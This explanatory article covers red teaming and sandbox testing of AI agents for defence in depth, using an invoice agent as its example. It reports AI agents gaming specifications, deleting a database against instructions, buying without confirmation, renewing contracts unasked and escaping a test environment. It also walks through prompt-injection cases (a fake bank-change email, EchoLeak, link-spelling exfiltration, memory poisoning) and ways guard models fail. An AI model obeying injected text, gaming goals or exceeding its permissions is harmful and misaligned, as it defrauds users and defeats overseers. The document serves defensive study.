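# Red teaming and sandboxed behavioural testing of AI agents in a defence-in-depth security strategy

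## What an AI agent is and why ordinary software tests miss some of its failures

An AI agent is a system in which a generative model, usually a large language model, chooses actions and carries them out through software tools over several steps. It can query a database, edit a file or place an order, then use the result to choose its next action. A chatbot, by contrast, returns text to a person, who decides what to do with it.

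This ability creates a security problem that established software tests only partly address, because they look mainly for faults in code. An agent can do damage even when all its code works as intended, because the model may respond to a piece of text, possibly written by a stranger, with a harmful action. Security teams therefore test agents' behaviour as well as their code. They attack an agent on purpose (red teaming), run it in an isolated environment where they can watch its actions (behavioural sandboxing), and record and grade what it did.

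### Model, harness and tools

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) describes an agent as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding software" that equips the model with tools (*Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, 2026). The scaffolding, which engineers often call the harness, is ordinary software that gives the model its tasks, tools and memory. The model only produces output, so it cannot open a mailbox or move money itself. To act, it produces a tool call, a structured request such as a database query, which the harness then carries out. The tools reach other systems, each with its own permissions and bugs.

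Changing the harness around a model can produce a different agent. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) points to cyber security benchmark results where a well-engineered harness mattered as much to capability as the model. Tests of the model alone are therefore weak evidence about the agent a company builds on it.

The model and harness work together in a cycle called the agent loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop for Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The harness assembles a prompt from the developer's standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, facts about the environment and the user's request. It sends this prompt to the model, which returns either a final answer or a tool call. If the model returns a tool call, the harness executes it, appends the call and its result to the prompt, and sends the longer prompt back so that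 the model can use the result in its next output. The loop ends when the model returns a final answer, and a single user request may involve hundreds of tool calls before then.

Each new prompt contains the whole of the previous one until the conversation grows too long and the harness condenses it, so a sentence that enters at the second step can still influence the twentieth. Bolin also notes that the restrictions Codex places on its own command-line tool do not cover tools from outside servers, which have to enforce their own limits.

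### An invoice agent

A company might use an agent to process invoices. Each morning the agent reads new emails from suppliers, looks up the matching purchase orders in a database and drafts payments for finance staff to approve or reject. Its inputs are the company's standing instructions, the emails with their attachments, and the rows returned by the database. Employees write the instructions and maintain the database, but anyone with an email address can send messages to the mailbox.

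The agent can read that mailbox, run read-only queries on the order database (which also holds each supplier's bank details) and create payment drafts. Each draft includes a supplier, an account number, an amount, a purchase order and a short reference that the supplier will see. The agent cannot release money or edit a supplier's record.

The agent can still do harm. A draft payment may have the wrong account number or amount, or pay an invoice a second time. Another supplier's confidential prices could end up in the reference text. An invoice that the agent overlooks goes unpaid. Human approval helps, but a person who checks forty tidy drafts a day without seeing the emails behind them has little reason to question one account number.

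Broader permissions would make all this worse. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, a guide by the Australian Cyber Security Centre and five agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, describes a hypothetical procurement agent with wide access to financial systems, email and contracts. An intruder compromises one low-risk tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's privileges, alters contracts and approves payments. The logs look legitimate because a trusted agent performed every action. The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. An agent involved in payments is hard to reconcile with that advice, even if it can only write drafts.

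### Why a supplier's email can act as an instruction

Conventional programs can keep instructions apart from data. In a parameterised database query, a supplier's name is passed as a value, and the database will not execute it whatever characters it contains. This is the standard defence against SQL injection, an attack in which someone types database commands into a field on a web form, for example.

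Language models have no equivalent of a parameterised query. A model receives one sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words, encoded as numbers) and predicts what comes next. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that nothing inside the model separates "data" from "instructions", so developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection. Harnesses do label the parts of a prompt. In the interface that Codex uses, every item has a role, and a developer's message should carry more weight than a user's. Developers also train models to put trusted instructions ahead of any text in the data that looks like an instruction. These measures make a model less likely to follow a stranger's text, but none enforces a boundary between data and instructions as a parameterised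 query does.

Indirect prompt injection, or agent hijacking, exploits this weakness. An attacker with no access to the agent places instructions in material that the agent will read. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in their CV telling the recruiter's model to approve them for interview.

Suppose the invoice agent receives an email with a plausible invoice and a note at the bottom saying that the supplier has changed banks and that payments should now go to the account number below. The model requests the new emails, and the harness fetches them and appends their text to the prompt. The note is now in the same sequence of tokens as the company's own instructions, and the model's next tool call may create a payment draft with the new account number. In that case, the mailbox has returned an email, the harness has run a permitted call, and the payment system has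 stored a valid draft, all without anyone breaking into a system.

Such an email is hard to filter out because honest suppliers do change banks and nothing in the message is malformed. David C warns against relying on lists of forbidden phrases, because an attacker can reword a request endlessly, and finds it more useful to compare the agent to a "confused deputy", a program with privileges that an outsider tricks into using them on the outsider's behalf. Here, the sender cannot create a payment draft but may trick the agent into creating one. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* draws on a public contest in which participants found at least one successful attack on each of 13 leading models, so the weakness is not confined to poor models.

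### Attack, error and unauthorised shortcuts

A bad payment can also happen without an attacker. The agent may make a mistake, such as reading a subtotal as the total or matching an invoice to last month's order. It may also pursue its task by means that nobody authorised. A common form is specification gaming, in which a system meets the literal terms of a goal but defeats its purpose. ASD's ACSC gives the example of an agent tasked with maximising a system's uptime that disables security updates because they require a restart. Similarly, if the invoice agent is instructed to leave no invoice unmatched, it could attach the number of an unrelated open order to an invoice that has no purchase order so that the draft goes through.

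CAISI counts harm from an uncompromised model as a security risk, alongside attacks and deliberately planted backdoors. Its notice mentions models that game their specifications or pursue the wrong objectives. *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), argues that inconsistency should also count as a security risk. It gives the hypothetical example of an airline's agent that approves a refund in three of five identical attempts and denies it in the other two. The airline has no working refund policy, even though no one has attacked the agent and it has no hidden aim.

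The outcome of an incident does not always reveal its cause. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it, and OpenAI's Operator, which made a purchase without the required user confirmation. Either could have been a mistake or an unauthorised shortcut. Similarly, a wrong account number on an invoice could come from an attacker's email, a misread digit in a scanned attachment, or an agent that supplied a missing number to finish the job. The cause matters because the remedies differ. Attackers will try new wording to get around a fix, a problem that does not arise with scanning errors.

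### What conventional tests check

*Guidelines on Minimum Standards for Developer Verification of Software* (Black, Guttman and Okun, 2021) sets out the techniques that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology expects any software developer to use. Four of the most familiar techniques would each find faults in the invoice agent.

| Test | What it checks | A fault it could find in the invoice agent |
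|---|---|---|
| Code review | A person reads the code and asks whether it does what it should | The payment tool accepts drafts without checking who sent them |
| Static analysis | A program examines the code, without running it, for known patterns of weakness | The harness pastes a supplier's name directly into a database query |
| Dynamic scanning | A program sends inputs to a running web service and watches for anomalies | An error page reveals the name of an internal database table |
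| Unit test | A test runs one small piece of code on chosen inputs and compares the output with the expected one | The currency converter rounds in the wrong direction |

All of these remain necessary, because the harness and the systems behind it are ordinary software. They also have limits that predate agents. For instance, static analysis tools struggle to find access-control faults, and many of their warnings are false alarms. Black and colleagues set machine-learning code aside as needing specialised testing.

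They recommend that a set of tests execute at least 80% of a program's statements, but warn that even very high coverage guarantees little. Coverage guarantees even less for an agent, because an honest email and a fraudulent one can pass through exactly the same lines of the harness, and the difference between a good draft and a bad one arises inside the model. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that works on risks from AI, observed in its own submission to CAISI that an input can transform what an agent does with no change to the underlying code. In *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) draw on experience of running agents at the AI company Perplexity and add that agents upset assumptions about where authority ends and how predictably a program will run.

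### Varying outputs, ordinary language and long chains of action

A unit test normally relies on the same input giving the same output. Rabanser and colleagues measured how far agents depart from this. They tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 tasks that require web browsing and work with files, and on 26 customer service tasks for a simulated airline. Each agent attempted each task five times. The researchers set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses among possible tokens, to zero where the model allowed it. Results still varied from run to run, which they attributed to causes such as tiny rounding differences and changes in server load.

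They scored the consistency of each task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of attempts that succeeded. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, because its behaviour is predictable, while one that succeeds half the time scores 0. If approval is the right answer in Princeton's refund example, three approvals in five give a *p* of 0.6 and a score of only 0.04. Consistency was low across all the models, and the larger ones were often no more consistent than the smaller ones, perhaps because they have more ways of doing a task. An agent that mishandles a given invoice 10% of the time has a 90% chance of passing a single test of that invoice.

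The variety of inputs an agent can receive also makes it hard to test. A fuzzer, which feeds a program large numbers of generated inputs, is typically used to find crashes and other gross misbehaviour. Agents cope fairly well with that kind of problem. When Rabanser and colleagues injected faults such as failed logins and broken tool calls with a probability of 20%, most models' success rates held up well. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning lowered success rates more, though how much varied widely between models. A supplier might write "kindly settle the attached" where others write "invoice enclosed". A fuzzer would not flag that difference, and the number of such variations is practically unlimited.

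The harness's code lists the tools that an agent may use, but the model picks the sequence of actions during the run, so a reviewer cannot determine that sequence from the code beforehand. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents chose similar kinds of action from one run to the next but took them in varying order. Chu (2026) emphasises in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* that harm can also come from a combination of steps that are each permissible. For example, the invoice agent may read an email, query an order and create a draft. Each step would pass a permission check, but together they can prepare a payment to a thief.

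Better models have narrowed part of this gap. In the customer-service tasks, the newest models broke the rules much less often than older ones, and serious violations were rare. Incorrect charges and refunds were still the most common violation, which is a concern for anyone who wants an agent to handle invoices. Rabanser and colleagues used a language model to judge the violations, which weakens the evidence.

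Ordinary code can close part of the gap too. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the organisations and researchers who answered CAISI's request widely agreed that established security principles still apply to agents but need adapting. The company could add a rule that rejects any draft whose account number differs from the one on file. That rule would defeat the bank-details email however it was worded, and a unit test could confirm that it works. The rule would not catch a draft that sends the wrong amount to the right account, which is one reason to use several layers of protection.

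## Defence in depth: the argument for layers and the place of testing

Defence in depth means protecting a system with several different controls, so that if one fails, the others may still stop an attack. A company could protect the invoice agent with four controls. A filter screens incoming emails for hidden instructions. The model's training makes it less likely to follow any that get through. The payment tool checks account numbers against those on file, and finance staff review the payments that pass this check.

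The argument for defence in depth has two premises: every control sometimes fails, and different controls fail on different attacks. If both are true, another control will often stop an attack that gets past the first, so the controls together stop more attacks than the best of them would alone.

### How controls fail

Strong evidence shows that every control sometimes fails, whether it relies on people, models or ordinary code. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, has an "auto mode" in which a separate model checks each action before it runs. In August 2026, Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", reported on Anthropic's comparison of this mode with human reviewers. In the study of 1,053 paid testers, a clearly dangerous command replaced one routine permission request partway through each session. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. Auto mode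 would have blocked 89% of the commands and missed about one in nine.

Deterministic controls, which ordinary code enforces without relying on a model's judgement, fail in another way, because the code can correctly enforce a flawed rule. Anthropic's chat assistant, Claude, could open only web addresses that the user had typed or that a search had returned, with an exception for links on pages it had already opened. The rule was meant to stop an attacker from getting Claude to put private data into an address and visit it. In July 2026 Willison described how Ayush Paul exploited the exception with a page of links, one for each letter of the alphabet. By following them in the right order, Claude spelled out the user's name, home city and employer to the site's owner. Anthropic has since removed the exception.

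The premise that different controls fail on different attacks is less well supported, though Chu offers a partial proof. If a control reads only one kind of data, and an attack leaves that data unchanged, the control cannot detect the attack. A filter on incoming email, for instance, cannot detect a corrupted row in the order database. This shows that one control is not enough, but not that two controls that examine the same attacks will miss different ones.

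A determined attacker can also combine several unrelated flaws. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, recounts EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that the security firm Aim Labs discovered. It began with an email and had to get past several controls:

- Classifiers looked for injected instructions, so the email addressed its instructions to the human recipient and never mentioned an AI.
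- A filter removed links to outside websites but overlooked a less common way of writing a link.
- The filter for images had the same gap.
- A browser policy restricted where images could load from, but it allowed a Microsoft Teams address that forwarded requests to any site.

Each control might have stopped a cruder attack. Together they failed against someone who had studied them all.

### Independent and shared failure

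Suppose every attack must pass three controls, and each control misses 10% of attacks. If the failures are independent, getting past one control makes an attack no more likely to get past the next, so the miss rates multiply: 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001. Of 10,000 attacks, 10 get past all three controls.

Now suppose that 5% of attacks exploit a weakness that all three controls share. Those 500 attacks go straight through. The other 9,500 face the controls as before, and nine or ten of them succeed. In total about 510 attacks get through, or 5.1%, which is some fifty times as many as before. In general, the share that gets through is

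c + (1 − c) × m₁ × m₂ × … × mₙ

where *c* is the share of attacks that exploit the common weakness and each *m* is one control's miss rate on the remaining attacks.

The total can never fall below *c*, however many controls with the same weakness the company adds. A fourth such control that missed 10% of the attacks that don't exploit the weakness would only reduce the total from 5.10% to 5.01%. A fourth control that lacked the weakness, and independently missed 10% of all attacks, would reduce it to 0.51%.

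Testing the controls one at a time hides this. Tested alone, each of the three would miss 14.5% of attacks, made up of the 5% that exploit the shared weakness and a tenth of the rest. A team that multiplied the three miss rates would expect 0.3% of attacks to get through all three controls, but 5.1% would. The team has to send the same attacks through all the controls together to discover the difference.

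Controls can share a weakness, most obviously when a guard model, which checks an agent's inputs or actions, is built on the same base model as the agent. Wording that works against one is likely to work against the other. Chu recommends using different model families against attacks that spread from agent to agent, but models from different makers may still share flaws. In June 2026 Willison discussed research by Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who found that models infer where text comes from partly by its style, whatever its label. When the researchers rewrote malicious text so that it looked less like a model's own reasoning, the average success rate of their attacks fell from 61% to 10%. Using a guard model from another company will not help much if that model has the same flaw.

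Controls may also depend on the same information. The invoice agent's account-number rule compares each draft with the supplier's record, and a careful approver would consult that record too. If someone has already changed the bank details there, both checks will pass a payment to a thief. Shared access causes a similar problem. ASD's ACSC advises organisations to isolate agents from their logs so that the agents cannot write to them. Otherwise an intruder who takes over an agent could also erase the evidence that a monitoring system relies on.

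The formula has two limitations. Its percentages describe a particular mix of attacks, but an attacker who discovers a weakness shared by several controls will mostly exploit that weakness. It also assumes that controls do not interfere with each other. In August 2026 the security researcher Johann Rehberger got Claude Code to run a malicious program while auto mode was on. Willison recounts that in a few runs the agent noticed the program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the command.

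### What controls do and what tests do

Controls can prevent an attack, detect it or limit the harm it does. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) groups controls by when they apply in an agent's work: filters on what it reads, checks on its plan, permission gates and isolation when it acts, anomaly detection afterwards, and logs throughout. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends placing each control as close as possible to the effect it limits. For the invoice agent, that means enforcing payment rules in the payment tool, so that they apply regardless of what the model has read.

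A test blocks nothing. It shows whether the controls work, and it reduces risk only if someone acts on the result.

| Control on the invoice agent | What it does | What a test would try |
|---|---|---|
| Email filter | Prevents some hidden instructions from reaching the model | The same false bank notice in many wordings |
| Account-number rule | Prevents drafts to unknown accounts | A draft with a new number, through every route into the payment tool |
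| Alert on unusual drafts | Detects duplicates and odd amounts | A second copy of a paid invoice, or a total that is slightly too high |
| Human approval | Prevents a bad draft from becoming a payment | False drafts mixed in with genuine ones |
| Daily payment limit | Limits the loss if everything else fails | Many small drafts whose total exceeds the limit |

A test of one control estimates its miss rate in the formula, while attacks on the whole system can reveal a weakness that controls share. ASD's ACSC recommends regularly assessing whether an agent can get around its guardrails, monitors, input filters and human approvers, and using the results to validate those controls.

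The word "sandbox" can be confusing here because it refers to both a control and a place for testing. In production, a sandbox limits the harm an agent can do by confining it. Before deployment, a sandbox lets a security team safely observe how the agent misbehaves. This test sandbox provides no protection once the agent is deployed, even if the agent passed its tests.

### The case for restricting what agents can do

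Security specialists disagree about how much a layered defence should rely on models. One view is that security cannot depend on defences that work only some of the time, so designers must restrict what the agent can do.

Willison makes this argument about data theft. An agent is dangerous when it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside world, which he calls the "lethal trifecta". Companies sell products that they say catch 95% of attacks on such agents, but in web security, he writes, "95% is very much a failing grade". This is because attackers can try again. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, 14 attempts would give them a better than even chance. Against the invoice agent, each attempt takes one email.

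On this view, a designer should assume that anyone who gets text into the prompt controls everything the model does next. Willison endorses a set of design patterns by Luca Beurer-Kellner and colleagues that limit the harm if this happens. In one, the agent chooses its tool calls before it reads anything untrusted. If a user asks it to email today's schedule to a manager, a malicious calendar entry might corrupt the text of the email but could not change who receives it. In another, which suits invoices, a separate model reads each file and returns only a yes or no on whether it is relevant, so hidden text can at worst make the answer wrong at that step.

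Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a test that a developer can apply to a design. Until someone finds a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in a single session:

- it processes untrustworthy inputs;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it changes state or communicates externally.

An agent that needs all three should not run without supervision, such as human approval. The invoice agent has all three, because it reads strangers' emails, can see bank details and confidential prices, and creates drafts with a reference that the supplier will see. Approval by finance staff would satisfy the rule. The company could also have ordinary code fill in the account number and the reference, which would leave the model much less to get wrong.

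Restrictions make agents less useful. OpenAI introduced a Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT in June 2026 that limits outgoing network requests, so a successful injection has fewer ways to send data out. Willison welcomed it because it does not depend on a model's judgement, but OpenAI's head of security said that it was "not meant for everyone" and reduced functionality. Meta concedes that some desirable agents will not fit its rule, such as background processes that would be pointless if a person had to keep approving their actions. Even the invoice agent's account-number rule creates work, because someone must verify the new details whenever a supplier really does change banks. OpenAI warns that if controls make legitimate work too difficult, people may turn to tools with less oversight.

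### The case for combining rules with models

In *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents*, Díaz, Kern and Olive (2025) propose combining fixed rules with defences that use AI. A policy engine intercepts each action and applies the rules, which might block any purchase over $500 and ask the user to confirm one between $100 and $500. Behind these rules are the AI-based defences, which include training against examples of attacks and guard models that look for signs of trouble. The authors argue that fixed rules handle context badly and cannot anticipate new threats. They also accept that the AI-based defences offer no guarantees and are inadequate on their own where an action is critical or irreversible.

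The best argument for the combination is that somebody has to write each rule in advance, in terms that code can check. OpenAI gives the example of an invoice agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that its work can continue. The supplier and the amount may be within the rules, but the renewal commits the company to a contract that nobody asked the agent to sign. OpenAI proposes limiting the agent's authority to its task and requiring separate approval for new commitments. Something still has to recognise the renewal as a new commitment, and a model may do that better than a list of rules.

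Human approval, on which many restricted designs depend, looks weak. The 13.6% refusal rate in Anthropic's study is a problem for anyone who treats it as the safe option, although the testers were not guarding their own company's money. Meanwhile, model-based defences have improved. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to attack Claude Code in auto mode with 72 prompt-injection scenarios, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against its three newest models. Willison reports that in a separate public challenge, about 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts to extract a secret from an email assistant, and all of them failed.

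He replies that 6,000 failures do not rule out success by a more sophisticated attacker. Rehberger's attack on auto mode, less than three weeks after Anthropic published its results, supports this point. It worked about 80% of the time. The agent unpacked an archive and ran apparently harmless code, which loaded a malicious file from the same archive. As a reader pointed out to Willison, this was not really prompt injection, because the agent never followed an attacker's instruction. The result is therefore consistent with the 720 failed injections, but it shows that they are little evidence about other kinds of attack.

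The two sides disagree less than their rhetoric suggests, since both want deterministic controls on the worst outcomes. Meta recommends tools that classify possible injections as a complement to its rule, and calls defence in depth "a critical component" where a single layer is likely to fail. Google has published a demonstration customer-service agent built on the assumption that the model may be compromised, with safeguards placed outside it, according to Help Net Security's *Google's $10,000 refund test shows why AI agents need zero trust*. The two sides still disagree about whether a defence without guarantees is worth adding. It seems worthwhile if it covers attacks that the rules would allow, because missing 10% of those is better than missing all of them. It becomes harmful if a company gives the agent wider permissions because a guard model scored well. OpenAI sensibly says that advisory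 checks should never be the only protection against an effect that must not happen automatically.

Restrictions need testing as well. Ordinary code applies a mistaken rule as consistently as a correct one, so an attacker who finds the mistake can exploit it every time. Willison has collected several examples from 2026. Claude Cowork, an office agent, could send data only to approved internet addresses, but these included Anthropic's own service. Researchers at PromptArmor showed that an attacker could make the agent upload a user's files to the attacker's account on that service. Snowflake's Cortex agent treated a command for displaying files as safe to run without approval, and PromptArmor found a way to hide a malware download inside it. Reading the rules might have exposed either mistake, but the researchers found both by trying to break the system.

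### What the national cyber agencies recommend

The May 2026 guidance from ASD's ACSC and five partner agencies supports the layered approach. The agencies reason that an agent contains AI and conventional components, any of which may fail and compromise the whole system. They advise organisations to use overlapping controls and to apply them wherever information enters or leaves, including user inputs, tool calls and the model itself. They recommend using separate agents for different functions, with strict limits on what passes between them. The invoice agent could be split so that one agent reads emails and another, which never sees them, prepares the drafts.

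The agencies list both rules and models as guardrails, from simple filters to specialised machine learning, and they suggest using a second agent to check new tasks against policy. They insist that system designers or operators, never the agent, decide which actions need human approval. They also recommend red teaming and sandbox tests before deployment, but admit that current evaluation methods are immature. Small changes in wording can alter the results, and the tests cover only some of the conditions in which an agent will work.

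In a July notice, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) called for layers of defence throughout an AI system's life and added communication between agents to what should be secured. It also called for regular red teaming and said that AI-specific measures should "complement, not replace" established security practice. The notice followed an OpenAI test of hacking ability in which models escaped their test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had deliberately switched off the safeguards that normally restrict such activity, so containment depended more on the environment's isolation. The models escaped partly by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in third-party software.

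### Attacks without published defences

A layered defence can still have gaps where no layer exists. To look for them, Chu sorted 116 research papers from 2021 to April 2026 into a grid. Its seven rows are parts of an agent system, such as the model, its memory, its tools and the third-party components it uses. Its four columns show how soon harm follows once an attack is planted: at once, later in the same session, in a future session, or after a delay with no fixed limit, as with a hidden trigger in a model's weights.

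Seven of the 28 cells contained no published defence, and Chu found documented attacks in three of those seven. Two of the three involve dormant triggers or gradual drift, one through an agent's tools and the other among cooperating agents. In the third, a compromised outside component causes harm in a later session.

These counts are rough. Chu alone classified the papers and did not cover defences that companies use but don't publish. Another passage of the survey lists only four undefended cells rather than seven. The count of three cells with attacks may also be too low, since the survey describes several hidden-trigger attacks on model weights, which fall in another of the seven. The broader pattern, that published defences cluster around attacks that take effect quickly, is more believable.

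A hypothetical case from the survey shows why delayed attacks are hard to defend against. A customer sends a support agent a PDF containing tiny text that tells it to remember that large refunds for one user need no verification. The agent saves this in its long-term memory and handles the request normally. Six weeks later, in an unrelated session, it retrieves the note and approves a fraudulent $2,000 refund. Each session looks routine in the logs. Researchers have proposed defences for this attack, such as checking a new memory against several sources, but a filter that examines one session at a time would miss it.

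Tests have the same blind spot. None of the ten agent-security benchmarks Chu reviewed covers attacks that outlast a session, so they cannot show whether a defence against such attacks works. If the company gave the invoice agent a memory of its suppliers, testing it one morning at a time would no longer be enough. Chu recommends waiting at least five session changes between planting an attack and checking for its effect.

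## Red teaming an agent: what it is and how it is done

Red teaming is testing in which people or programs attack a system, with its owner's permission, to find out whether they can make it fail in a specified way. A red team working on the invoice agent might write supplier emails designed to make it draft a payment with the wrong account number. The testers report what they find so that someone can fix it.

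The term "red teaming" comes from war games. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces it to a tabletop game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces represented Prussian forces and red pieces the enemy. In Cold War simulations that the RAND Corporation ran for the US government, the red team played the Soviet Union. The National Security Agency brought the idea to computing in the 1980s, when independent evaluators began attacking classified systems on its behalf. Few AI developers knew the term when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Within a year, the hacker conference DEF CON had hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to that point.

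### How it differs from other tests

A vulnerability scanner is a program that checks machines and software for known weaknesses, such as outdated components. A red team starts from a harm and looks for any way to cause it. The two sometimes overlap, because an outdated component can make the harm possible. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes one such case from Microsoft's AI red team, in which an AI service for processing video relied on an old version of FFmpeg, a common video tool. A scanner could have flagged the version number, but the red team used a malicious video file to show that an attacker could exploit the flaw to reach the service's internal resources.

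In a penetration test, skilled testers try to get around a system's security features, usually under agreed limits on time and method. Red team exercises go further, according to US government guidance reproduced by ATO Pathways, because they simulate an attempt to disrupt the organisation's operations, may include deceiving its staff, and test how well it defends itself. The two are hard to separate for agents, and OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing*, a guide from a non-profit security project, lists prompt injection under both. Suppose a tester gets a malicious email past the invoice agent's filter. Stopping there and reporting the gap is close to a penetration test, while going on to see whether finance staff approve the resulting draft is closer to red teaming.

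Benchmarks use a fixed set of tasks and scoring method so that people can compare systems. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that a benchmark can measure only harms that someone has already defined, while a red team can discover new ones. Automated refusal testing falls between the two. It typically sends a model a list of forbidden requests and counts the refusals, as a benchmark does, but NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, classes it as red teaming and leaves it out of its guidance on other evaluations.

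Red teaming looks for what a system can do against its owner's wishes, whereas a capability evaluation measures what it can do in general. Microsoft's team did both when it investigated whether a language model could run telephone scams. They first tested a safeguard by prompting the model to ignore its safety training, which is called a jailbreak. Then they connected the model to speech software to test how persuasive it could be in conversation with a victim.

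### An exercise from start to finish

Red teaming begins with **authorisation and scope**. Before a security test, the owner and the testers agree on rules of engagement, which NIST (2008), the US standards institute, describes as detailed guidelines and constraints on how the test will run. For the invoice agent, the rules might let testers send any email to a copy of the mailbox and invent suppliers, but forbid them to contact real suppliers or touch the bank's systems. The rules should also name someone who can stop the test. Majumdar and colleagues would widen the scope to include design decisions, with red teams asking whether a system needs AI at all before anyone builds it. For the invoice agent, a red team might conclude that a model should never choose an account number.

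The testers then write a **threat model**, a description of who might cause harm, how, and what should stop them. Microsoft's template records the system, the actor, the techniques used, the weakness they exploit and the impact. Although the impact comes last in an attack, Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend starting with it and working backwards, because a team that starts with a favourite technique may find flaws that don't matter. A threat model for the invoice agent could look like this:

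| Attacker | Entry point | Forbidden outcome | Expected control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider posing as a supplier | Email or attached invoice | A draft that pays the outsider's account | Account-number rule in the payment tool |
| Genuine supplier who wants a rival's prices | Text in an invoice | Confidential prices in the payment reference | Ordinary code writes the reference |
| Genuine supplier who overcharges | A repeated or inflated invoice | A duplicate or excessive payment | Alert on unusual drafts, then human approval |
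| Employee or intruder with database access | Bank details in a supplier's record | A draft that pays the altered account | A second person verifies every change of bank details |
| None | An invoice with no purchase order | A draft matched to an unrelated order | Payment tool checks the order against the supplier and amount |

The database row is easy to forget because, according to Majumdar and colleagues, most AI experts overlook insiders. The last row has no attacker because Microsoft's template also covers ordinary users who run into a failure by accident.

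Next, the team decides how much **access** its imaginary attacker has. *AgentRedBench* (Dingeto and Leeney, 2026) tests agents that use workplace services such as Gmail and Salesforce. The attacker can write text that the agent will read in those services and can probe similar systems repeatedly, but cannot change the user's request, the standing instructions, the code or the model. *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems* (Zhu and Yang, 2026) lets the attacker plant only one piece of text and do nothing more once the agent starts. Repeated attempts are more realistic for the invoice agent, because a fraudster can send more than one email.

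Testers often know things an outsider would not, such as the names of the agent's tools, but a real attacker may be able to learn them too. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) draws on a year of attacks on deployed agents and reports that many of the most damaging ones depended on details of the system's design, which the red team often got by asking the agent.

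**Forbidden outcomes** need to be observable. For example, "the agent creates a draft whose account number differs from the supplier's verified record" can be checked in the payment system, while "the agent handles bank details insecurely" is open to dispute. Dingeto and Leeney similarly name the tool call that would count as success in each of their scenarios.

The team also lists every **entry point**, or place where outside text can reach the model. Besides emails, the invoice agent reads attachments, database rows and the error messages its tools return. OWASP AI Exchange recommends testing each entry point separately and sending the attack by the route real data would take. A tester who pastes an instruction straight into the prompt may bypass the email filter, or include hidden text that the PDF reader would have dropped.

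Before attacking the agent, the team should confirm that the controls work in normal conditions. Otherwise it cannot tell a control that fails under attack from one that nobody switched on. Testers can then start with simple attacks. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that basic techniques often worked as well as methods that use a model's internal calculations to optimise an attack, and real attackers rarely have the access those methods require. The testers vary the wording, combine techniques and run each attack several times. They also include honest invoices, to catch an agent that resists attacks only because it refuses every invoice.

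When an attack works, the team confirms the result by resetting the system, repeating the attack and counting how often it succeeds. It also checks that the forbidden draft exists and works out which controls should have stopped the attack.

**Severity** depends on more than an attack's success rate. OWASP AI Exchange ranks an agent's failures by how far the agent can act on its own, whether the effect lasts beyond the session, whether it can spread to other agents, and whether anyone can undo it. A wrong draft awaiting approval is fairly easy to undo. A false note about a supplier in the agent's memory may be worse, even if it has not yet caused a loss, because it could affect every later invoice from that supplier. The guide also warns against dismissing a serious outcome because it was rare in testing.

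The **report** should let someone else repeat the attack, so it records the steps and the versions, permissions and settings tested. Another team usually handles the **repair**. At Microsoft, the red team identifies risks and product teams develop the fixes. The testers then **retest** the agent with the original attack, variations on it and ordinary tasks, since a fix can create new problems. For example, a new instruction to distrust any mention of bank details might lead the agent to skip legitimate invoices.

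Retesting a fix against only the old attacks can make it look more effective than it is. Zhu and Yang built a monitor from the harmful action sequences their automated attacker had found, and that attacker's success rate fell to zero. This is a good result, but the monitor had the advantage of being based on the attacker's earlier work. A tougher retest gives the attacker time to study the fix.

### What changes when the target is an agent

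A red team can often judge a chatbot from a single reply, but an agent acts over several steps, each of which may look harmless. Microsoft describes "session context contamination", in which an attacker introduces information early in a session that distorts the agent's later decisions. For example, a supplier's first email might mention a new payment procedure without asking for anything, and a later invoice might refer to that procedure as though it were settled. A filter that checks each message on its own could allow both. OWASP AI Exchange recommends testing single messages and long exchanges separately, because a safeguard that works on the first turn may fail by the tenth.

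If an agent has memory, the problem can persist beyond one session, as in Chu's example of the planted refund note. Microsoft's testers often used prompt injection to plant false memories (memory poisoning), and one successful injection was enough. Testers must reset the agent after each run to measure a success rate cleanly, but they will miss memory poisoning unless they also run linked sessions in which the agent keeps its memory.

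An agent's permissions determine how much harm an attack can do, so testers need to attack it with the tools and permissions it will have when deployed, and repeat the exercise if these change. They can also send bad requests to the tools without involving the model, to check that ordinary code rejects them.

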